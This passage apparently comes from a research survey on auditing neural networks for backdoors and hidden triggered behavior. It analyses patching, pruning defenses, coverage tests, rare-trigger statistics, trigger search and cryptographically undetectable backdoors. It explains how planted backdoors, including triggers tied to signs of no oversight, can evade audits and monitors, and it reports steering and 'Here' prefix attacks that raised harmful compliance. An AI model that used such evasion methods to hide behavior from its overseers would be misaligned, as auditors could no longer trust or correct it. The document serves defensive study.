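A patch can also appear to confirm an explanation by activating a pathway that the network never uses on natural states. Grant and colleagues built a small ReLU network that sorts states into classes A and B and has one hidden unit that is silent on every natural state. They added the average difference between the two classes to a class-B state. The answer changed to A, as intended, but in one of the two cases only because the silent unit had switched on. When they moved the patched state back among the natural class-A states, the change disappeared. In an extended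 version of the network, the patch gave the expected answer in one context but a third answer, C, in another context that would not normally produce C.

Grant and colleagues conclude that ruling out such effects would require testing a patch in all possible contexts, which they call "infeasible in practice". They recommend reporting how far a patch moves the network from its natural states, and varying the context. Auditors would do best to treat a pathway that activates under a patch as a lead, and as evidence of hidden conditional behavior only once someone finds an input that activates it.

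### Backup heads and self-repair

Some components that look idle are harmless, and researchers discovered them only by removing other components. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads in the indirect-object circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. They selected the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the ablation and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four closely resemble ordinary Name Mover Heads. The others are more varied, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

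Interventions clearly did better than ordinary testing here, but this depended on knowing which heads to remove. An auditor can easily ablate each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads separately, but there are 487,344 ways to choose three of them, and the number grows for larger sets. Wang and colleagues could not check every subset of even the heads in their own circuit.

They suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the model's top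 answer also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, as McGrath and colleagues warn. The component may do nothing, other parts of the network may compensate for its loss, or the component may act only under a condition that the test inputs never meet.

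In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit after the head was ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

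Perhaps 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm rather than from another component. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

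In October 2026 a study argued that much of it does. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, most of the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already active before it. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for a little over half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees and measured the contribution E of other units further along. The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the value for the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

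E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with negative γ is a counterweight to the core neurons. If it has own = 0 and γ = −1, it normally lowers the verdict's score by 1, but it contributes 0 when the auditor removes the core neurons' signal. The score then falls by one point less than expected, which looks like a repair although nothing has switched on. A true backup's output would stay constant until the signal dropped below some level, and only then change.

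Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 followed the rule, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten attention heads that the method could reach also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

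The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and from units chosen because their weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The two extra doses also can't rule out a gentle curve. If the result holds more widely, audits could detect many apparent backups in the intact network, and fewer components would really be dormant.

### Dormancy as a warning sign

One possible defense against hidden behavior is to remove components that are inactive on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu et al., 2018) tested this on networks with backdoors for recognizing faces, speech and traffic signs. Earlier work had found that inputs with the trigger activated neurons that were otherwise inactive, so Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons in a late layer by their average activation on clean inputs and removed them one by one, starting with the least active.

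Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed matter for neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger. The next respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them weakens the backdoor without reducing accuracy. After that, pruning removes neurons that the network needs for clean inputs, and accuracy falls. They stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, and reported that the pruned networks were immune to the attacks. The full method then retrains the pruned network on clean data.

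This defense doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes the ideal measure as the difference between a neuron's activation with and without the trigger. Computing that difference requires inputs that contain the trigger, so the defense uses inactivity on clean data as a proxy. This proxy can flag neurons that the trigger doesn't affect and miss neurons that it does.

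Auditors can mistakenly suspect harmless components because they are inactive on the test inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that an attention head typically has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so many useful components will be inactive on a narrow test set. An auditor who tested a multilingual model only in English might remove the neurons it needs for Finnish, and the test scores wouldn't change.

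The other error is to miss backdoors that don't use dormant parts. *ToxScreen* (2026) applied five kinds of pruning to poisoned language models. For backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, removing whole attention heads or MLP layers damaged the backdoor more than the model's general ability. Removing individual weights throughout the model cut the attack's success rate to about 2%, but also reduced the score on a four-option test of general knowledge to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Backdoors that changed the sentiment of a model's answers were at least as spread out across the model as its general ability, and some grew stronger as the model got worse. In another type of network, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found that pruning the neurons least active on clean data left the backdoor in place, because the backdoor used neurons that also processed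 normal inputs.

Components that stay inactive on the test inputs can still hide conditional behavior. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons whose removal barely changes a language model's ordinary predictions can carry a harmful action that appears only with a trigger. It also showed that implanting such an action can leave traces in the weights. An automated inspection of the weights flagged 91.4% of the altered models and falsely flagged 9.7% of the clean ones, without needing an unaltered copy for comparison.

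Weight inspection can succeed here because the identical-record argument doesn't apply to it. In the ReLU gate example, w, c and the threshold of 6 are all visible in the weights, whether or not any test input opens the gate.

The chance that a flagged model has been altered depends on how common altered models are. Suppose that 100 models in a collection of 100,000 have been altered. At the rates Zeng and colleagues report, the inspection would flag about 91 of them and about 9,690 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be altered. A model that passed would be about a tenth as likely to be altered as a model picked at random from the collection, provided the attacker's method leaves the same kind of mark as the method Zeng's team tested.

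## Hidden behavior in a network whose every part is active

If hidden behavior can sit in components that the test inputs leave idle, a tester can add inputs until every component has been active, and distrust any that stay idle. In chip design, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues proposed flagging circuitry that goes unused during design-time tests, in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues then built malicious circuits that evade this check and still pass the tests, in *Defeating UCI*.

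A short logical formula shows why even a strict version of the repair fails. Its parts are gates that take two values, each 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both values are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

### Read's formula

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor and a defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. One possible defense looks at the pair of values entering each gate and flags any input that produces a pair random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defense. It takes n inputs and builds its answer in steps:

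g₁ = x₁

gₖ = (gₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ, for k = 2, …, n−1

output = gₙ₋₁

The intended function is xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. Each step simplifies to gₖ = (gₖ₋₁ OR xₙ) AND xₖ. If xₙ is 1, then gₖ is just xₖ and the output is xₙ₋₁, as intended. If xₙ is 0, the output should be 0, but gₖ becomes gₖ₋₁ AND xₖ, so the output is 1 when x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1. The formula is wrong only on the input (1, …, 1, 0), which is the trigger.

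On a random input, every gate still receives each of the four possible pairs with probability at least 1/8. With n = 50, the formula has 144 gates, and the probability that 100 random tests give every gate all four pairs is above 99.9%. The chance that those tests include the trigger is about one in eleven trillion.

### One wrong input in sixteen

With n = 4 the whole formula fits on two lines:

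g₂ = (x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂

g₃ = (g₂ OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

The output, g₃, should equal x₄ AND x₃. It is correctly 0 on the eight inputs with x₃ = 0 and correctly 1 on the four with x₃ = x₄ = 1. On the remaining four inputs, where x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, the right answer is 0.

| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | g₁ | g₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
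| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |

The next table counts how many of the 16 inputs send each pair of values to each gate.

| Gate | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ AND x₂ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| the result AND x₂, giving g₂ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x₄ AND x₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| g₂ OR (x₄ AND x₃) | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| the result AND x₃, giving g₃ | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

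Leaving out the trigger lowers each count by at most one, so the other 15 inputs still exercise every gate in every possible way. The formula gives the correct output on all 15.

These 15 tests show everything each gate can do, unlike an audit that never opens a dormant gate. Anyone who also knows the wiring can therefore work out the output for any input. All three premises of the hopeful argument are true, including the premise that the parts do the same thing on other inputs, but the conclusion is false because the hidden behavior comes from how the parts combine. With 50 inputs, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of input values to work through one by one.

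### A patch that gives the same result in a clean formula

Suppose an auditor tries activation patching on the four-input formula. On the input 0010, g₂ and the output are both 0. The auditor replaces g₂ with 1, its value on the input 0101, and the output changes to 1 even though x₄ is still 0. This suggests that something early in the chain can force the output without x₄, which is true in Read's formula.

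The formula has a twin that differs only at the start of the chain, where g₁ = xₙ instead of x₁. This twin is not in the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but it is easy to check by hand. In the twin, every later gₖ is xₙ AND xₖ, so the output is correct on every input and there is no trigger. Yet the same patch on 0010 also changes its output from 0 to 1. For all 16 inputs, setting g₂ to 1 makes the output of both formulas equal x₃, and setting it to 0 makes both outputs equal x₄ AND x₃, so fixing g₂ at a chosen value can never distinguish the two formulas.

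A careful auditor might notice that one gate in the twin, x₄ OR (x₄ AND x₂), never receives the pair 0,1. Starting the chain with g₁ = x₁ AND xₙ removes this clue. The twin is still correct on every input, and each of its gates again receives every pair at least 1/8 of the time. In long formulas, copying gₙ₋₂ from a random donor input produces the unwanted 1 in about one run in 16, with or without the backdoor.

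The patch shows that a certain internal state would cause the bad output, but the behavior is real only if some input reaches that state. An input can reach it in Read's formula, because gₙ₋₂ can be 1 while xₙ is 0 if x₁ to xₙ₋₂ are all 1, but no input can reach it in the twin.

### What would tell the two formulas apart

An auditor who knew what the early gates ought to compute could find the difference quickly. In the twin, g₂ always equals xₙ AND x₂. In Read's formula, g₂ differs from that value on one input in eight, and g₃ differs from its counterpart on one in 16. The rate keeps halving until the output is wrong on one input in 2ⁿ. Twenty random tests would reveal the mismatch at g₂ with 93% probability. But the auditor would need a trusted reference for the network's internal values as well as its answers.

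Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before inspecting it. Multiplied out, Read's formula becomes

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁)

The first bracket is 1 on only two inputs, so it now stands out as an almost dormant component. The twin reduces to the second bracket alone. A redundant xₖ in each step hid the backdoor. Without it, the OR gate late in the chain would almost never receive a 1 from gₖ₋₁ and a 0 from xₙ. Replacing xₙ with xₙ AND xₖ makes that pair of values common, because it also occurs on harmless inputs where xₙ is 1 and xₖ is 0. The algebra is easy in this case, but no known method quickly finds a revealing form for every formula.

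### Coverage in safety-critical software

Software engineers use structural coverage to measure how much of a program their tests exercise. Statement coverage, for example, requires the tests to run every statement. For the most critical flight software, US aviation guidance requires a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make each condition in a logical expression both true and false, and must show that each condition independently affects the expression's result.

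Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that engineers rely on coverage partly because it is risky to draw conclusions about software without testing every possible input. They describe coverage as a way to decide when to stop testing. Full coverage means the tests exercised every part of the code, which helps engineers find forgotten or unreachable code, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is right on untested inputs.

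How strict MC/DC is also depends on how the program is structured. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) compares two equivalent versions of each of four avionics systems, one with long logical expressions and one that splits them into steps with a single operator. Tests that satisfied MC/DC on the split version achieved only 13% to 68% coverage on the version with long expressions, and they missed more of the faults that the researchers had planted. When the researchers checked only the outputs of one system, these tests found about 1.5% of the faults, while equally large test suites built from the long expressions found 25%.

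Whether MC/DC catches Read's backdoor depends on the same distinction. If the auditor checks the formula one gate at a time, it can pass without any test that contains the trigger. If the auditor treats the formula as one long expression, MC/DC requires a test in which x₁ is 1 and determines the output, and only the trigger qualifies. Someone still has to find that input, and Gay and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches systematically for inputs with a stated property. Full coverage also doesn't rule out faults in general, since test suites with the highest achievable MC/DC often found well under 100% of the planted faults.

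### From gates to neurons

The simplest counterpart for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold. It is a weak requirement. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and notes that unusual behavior could still appear afterward.

Later criteria measure neurons jointly. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed measuring how the neurons in each layer vary together, and reported that this measure correlates substantially with a test suite's ability to reveal defects. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), found flaws in that study's design and concluded that the criterion is unreliable.

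*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of criterion on five transformer language models. Coverage usually rose with the diversity of the test inputs. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the gain came from novelty alone. The errors came from adversarial examples, which attackers make by altering ordinary inputs. Backdoors might affect coverage differently, but its weak response to these errors makes it a poor basis for ruling out others.

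Read's formula is in some ways an easy case, because each gate has only four possible pairs of inputs and an auditor can observe all of them. A neuron combines many continuous values, and networks represent many features with the same neurons, so one neuron may be active for several unrelated reasons. An auditor who knows that the tests activated a neuron still doesn't know which of those reasons they covered. Testing every on/off combination of 128 neurons would take about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs.

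In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built something close to Read's trick inside four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by planting pathways that stay inactive on every benchmark prompt but can switch on under an intervention. One kind of pathway shifts 128 existing neurons at once and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal. They then looked for interventions that had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. A check that forces each neuron back into its normal range caught 80–94% of these when individual neurons had left that range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was abnormal.

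Comparing whole patterns of activation with natural ones caught some of what neuron-by-neuron checks missed, but not reliably. In six of the eight pairings of model and task, this check scored an answer from a planted pathway above a genuine one 73–90% of the time. In the other two, it did so 48% and 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The pathways were artificial, and Liu and Chen say their results don't show how often such pathways arise naturally.

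A backdoor learned in training can also use components that are active on ordinary text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger, a three-word Latin phrase, makes the models switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues used patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language in ordinary text. The two sets shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, while random sets would share almost none.

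An auditor working with ordinary text would see that these heads are active, correctly conclude that they control the output language, and have no reason to suspect a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues warn that defenses based on abnormal activations may miss such triggers. Language heads were obviously useful for their trigger, though, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components similarly. Read designed his formula to mislead. Ordinary training doesn't have that aim, but Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense.

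### Internal states that no prompt produces

An internal state can cause a behavior even if no input produces that state. This distinction also matters for activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream while a model runs. Steering can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, and researchers often take this as a sign that its safety training is fragile.

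Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under assumptions that fit common models, there is almost surely no prompt that exactly reproduces a steered state, meaning one changed by adding a vector. The set of possible prompts is countable, so the states they produce are a countable set in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one almost never produces another. In three small models, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from natural activations failed on steered ones at the first token.

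The theorem covers only exact matches. A prompt that produced nearly the same state might cause the same behavior, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Auditors might also use interventions whose effects are closer to those of prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods don't change activations the way prompts do, and that adjusting the steering strength at each token narrows the difference. The adjustment worked less well for complex instructions.

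A model can also produce the same behavior in another way. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their replies with "Here" and measured how often they complied with 572 harmful requests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised compliance from 3.8% to 92.8%, while steering raised it to 99%. A version with extra training against internal perturbations complied with 91% of the requests under steering but none without it, whether or not its replies began with "Here". Steering made the two models look almost equally vulnerable, although the one-word attack worked only on the first, and some other prompt may still work on the second.

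## How many inputs it takes to meet a rare trigger

To catch a hidden behavior on a real input, an auditor has to run the network on an input that contains the trigger. Let e be the probability that a randomly drawn test input contains it. One input misses the trigger with probability 1 − e, so m independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − e)^m ≈ exp(−em)

For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, the chance of missing it has to fall to 0.05, which takes m ≈ ln(20)/e inputs, or about 3/e. A trigger present in one test input in a million therefore takes about three million inputs. With a million inputs, the auditor would miss it 37% of the time.

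The same calculation bounds the trigger rate when every test run is clean. Suppose 10,000 independent runs are all clean. If the trigger rate were 3 in 10,000 or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after m clean runs is 3/m. A service with a million requests a day could have a trigger rate below this bound and still receive almost 300 triggering requests daily.

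The bound holds only for the test distribution. It also assumes that the auditor would recognize the bad behavior and that the trigger works every time. If the trigger works only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many inputs.

### Many interventions on few inputs

Suppose an auditor applies 1,000 different interventions to each of 1,000 inputs, and all million results are clean. Results from the same input aren't independent, so the sample size for the rule of three is 1,000, not a million. The audit therefore limits the trigger rate to about 3 in 1,000, the same as 1,000 ordinary runs would. If the trigger occurs in one input in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 inputs contains it, and then none of the million runs does either.

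Patching can require fewer inputs when the trigger is a combination, like the earlier gate that needs both feature A and feature B. If each occurs independently in one input in 1,000, both occur together in one input in a million, so ordinary sampling needs about three million inputs. An auditor who swaps the right component between inputs needs only one input with A and another with B, and about 3,700 inputs will include at least one of each with 95% probability. But a random swap still has only a one-in-a-million chance of bringing A and B together, so the auditor still needs millions of runs. Random swaps reduce the number of runs only when A and B occur together less often than they would by chance, as in the earlier example, where they never did.

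Attackers use such combinations. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that plant two or more triggers at once. One of them, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, succeeded every time after the attackers poisoned 3% of its training data.

### Rare in testing, common in use

A trigger that is rare in testing may be common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. Snow may be rare in the test data, but a driver in a snowy region meets it on almost every trip.

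Let d be the probability that an input in use contains the trigger. The auditor wants to estimate the network's risk, its average loss in use on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. If an unsafe network behaves identically to a safe one except when the trigger is present, their risks differ by at least dL.

Run both networks on the same m test inputs. With probability (1 − e)^m, none of the inputs contains the trigger. The two records are then identical, so the auditor must give the same estimate for both networks. The errors of that one estimate add up to at least dL, since the two true risks are that far apart. For at least one of the networks, the expected error is therefore at least (dL/2)(1 − e)^m. Srivastava's proof goes through a hypothesis test, which loses a factor of two, and arrives at

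expected error ≥ (dL/4)(1 − e)^m

Suppose the trigger occurs in one test input in 100,000 but in 5% of inputs in deployment, and always causes complete failure, so L = 1. After 10,000 tests, (1 − e)^m is still 0.905, and the bound is 0.05/4 × 0.905, or about 0.011. However the auditor analyzes the results, the estimate will be off by more than one percentage point on average for one of the two networks. After a million tests, the bound is below one in a million because the auditor has almost certainly met the trigger.

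Srivastava proves this for black-box tests, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. But the proof depends only on the networks producing identical records, so it also applies to interventional audits of networks that match internally. The ReLU gates with c = 0 and c = 1,000 match in this way as long as no intervention opens the gate.

### Auditors who choose their queries

Auditors can follow up on odd results and try inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, instead of drawing inputs at random. Srivastava has a second theorem for this case, but its bound is much weaker.

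The proof scatters the triggers at random. Give every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and let the triggers be the inputs whose number is below e. The results on tested inputs tell the auditor nothing about the numbers of untested ones. Each new query therefore has the same probability e of hitting a trigger, whatever the strategy, and m queries hit one with probability at most me. The bound is

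expected error ≥ (eL/4)(1 − me)

In the example above, that is about 0.0000023, about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random sampling, because d has dropped out. Triggers scattered at random are just as rare among inputs in use as anywhere else, so their average rate there is also e. An auditor who ran no tests and reported the safe network's risk would be off by only 0.00001 on average, even if the network were the unsafe one. An error that small matters if a single failure would be a catastrophe, but the example doesn't describe a network that looks safe in testing and often fails in use.

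That case requires whoever supplies the deployment inputs to know where the triggers are. Srivastava acknowledges this and gets the larger gap from a cryptographic assumption, under which the deployment side holds a secret key for making triggers. An ordinary secret would also work against an auditor who can only send queries. If the trigger is a random 20-digit password at the start of the input, a million queries find it with probability at most one in 10¹⁴, while people who know it can use it any number of times.

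### What a probe would need

Srivastava's last theorem is more optimistic. It gives the auditor a probe, which is a detector that reads the network's internals and reports whether the trigger condition holds. The probe's quality γ is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within r, with probability at least 1 − η, the theorem requires

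m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

samples from testing and as many from use. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8. Estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 61,700 samples of each kind, no matter how rare the trigger is in testing.

An auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't meet these conditions, because measuring how many trigger inputs a probe flags requires having trigger inputs. The theorem also assumes the auditor has random samples of the inputs in use. An auditor who had those and could score the network's outputs on them wouldn't need a probe, because averaging the loss on 738 samples would give the same precision, by Hoeffding's inequality.

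The formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. If the same probe is used with a trigger present in 10% of inputs, both in testing and in use, and the loss is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the true risk is 0.1. The formula gives 0.012, even with unlimited data. The proof that the correction is unbiased includes factors missing from the formula. Even with a repaired formula, an auditor would still need tests that contain the trigger to estimate the loss on trigger inputs. White-box access may well help an auditor, but this theorem doesn't establish how much.

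### Triggers that are easier to find

Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained networks behave this way. A randomly scattered trigger has no pattern to search for, whereas triggers planted in language models are usually words, phrases or topics, and the models often also respond to inputs that nearly match them.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a prompt contained a five-token tag, then gave them random subsets of the tag's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while a small Phi-4 model was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other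 than the original trigger could set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

A trigger can be much easier to find if partial matches also set off the hidden behavior. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token strings, which is too many to test. But if one token of the trigger is enough to set off the behavior, the auditor can try all 100,000 tokens.

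Guided search is possible if the network responds even slightly to inputs that nearly match the trigger. The gradient of the network's output with respect to its input shows which input changes would make a chosen bad output more likely. If each correct token raised that probability measurably, a searcher could find the five tokens one at a time in at most 500,000 trials. The gradient would not help if nothing changed until all five were right. The searcher also has to know which bad output to look for.

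The trading firm Jane Street ran a puzzle contest to find triggers, some easy and some hard, planted in a small warmup model and three large ones. The warmup model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that the firm later said this trigger was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. About 15 people found the warmup trigger. Three found the first large model's trigger, a grid of cells for Conway's Game of Life, and nobody fully identified the other two.

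That first large model had a much narrower trigger. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant's account, reports that the model responded to a bare grid of dots and capital O's, but not when the words "Solve this" came before the grid or when X's marked the live cells instead of O's. The entrant tried prompts and activations without success, then found the trigger by comparing the model's weights with those of the original model.

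Searchers can also exploit what a model has memorized. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models only the marker that opens a user's turn and had them continue the text under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so a few hundred outputs could replace a search through 10²⁵ strings.

This works less well when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a similar approach on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it.

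Qin, Hua and colleagues argue that the triggers that matter for alignment are those based on meaning, such as signs that nobody is overseeing the model. *ToxScreen* recovered some planted triggers but describes triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation as more dangerous. It leaves open how to recover a trigger that a few tokens can't describe. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

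The reply therefore works best against careless attackers. It may also help with behavior that nobody planted, since nobody will have trained the model to ignore near misses. But then the model has no poisoned examples to leak, and the auditor may not know what to look for.

### Forecasting from the most extreme results

Counting only successes and failures throws information away, because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution, and a query that produced a harmless answer might produce a harmful one on another run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a query's elicitation probability, p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior of interest. They use the highest values of p in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger deployment.

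They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

so Q(n) rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

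For example, suppose that one query in 100 has p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has p above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has p above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has p above 1.7%. The auditor has made this forecast from 1,000 queries, perhaps without seeing any harmful answers.

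In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these experiments, they used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. In another test, on power-seeking and similar choices by a model under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

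An auditor who estimates p by repeated sampling needs many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with an intervention. The method steers the model toward harmful answers, then weights each answer by the probability that the unsteered model would give it, divided by the probability that the steered model would. The weighted average estimates the behavior of the unsteered model, so the estimate does not depend on whether any prompt can produce the steered state. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

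Their results also show that a single clean run can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

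Testers can also reweight inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which benchmark problems a model tends to fail, samples those more often and corrects for the oversampling, to measure failure rates as low as one in 100,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such methods deliberately cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It trains agents so that a few tasks give a more accurate forecast of their worst cases.

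Forecasting depends on assumptions that a hidden trigger can violate. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, and they did not study what happens when that distribution changes. The method also needs enough test queries with small but measurable probabilities of the behavior to estimate how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

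Suppose a backdoor makes p equal to 1 when a password is present and leaves it unchanged otherwise. In a test without the password, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, will be the same with or without the backdoor. If inputs that nearly match the password raise p to, say, one in 1,000, their scores may be among the ten highest and raise the forecast before anyone has found the password. This can happen only if the test includes some of these near misses and the attacker has not trained the model to ignore them.

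## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A network's backdoor must be in its weights, so an auditor who has the weights might find it by analyzing them, without a test input that triggers it. For certain networks, however, cryptographers have proved that no analysis can find the backdoor in a reasonable time unless it can also solve problems that modern cryptography assumes are too hard.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data. But a dishonest company could keep a secret key and use it to sell approvals. The key would let the company make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

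### Two kinds of undetectability

Suppose an honest training procedure returns a network h, and a dishonest one returns a network h̃ together with a key. Anyone who has the key can turn an input into a slightly different one for which h̃ gives another answer. Both procedures make random choices, so each can produce many different networks. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A that passes or fails a network,

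| P(A passes h) − P(A passes h̃) | is negligible

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a number the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to find. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by only sending inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even when given the complete network, including every weight. This is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

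### A backdoor for any model

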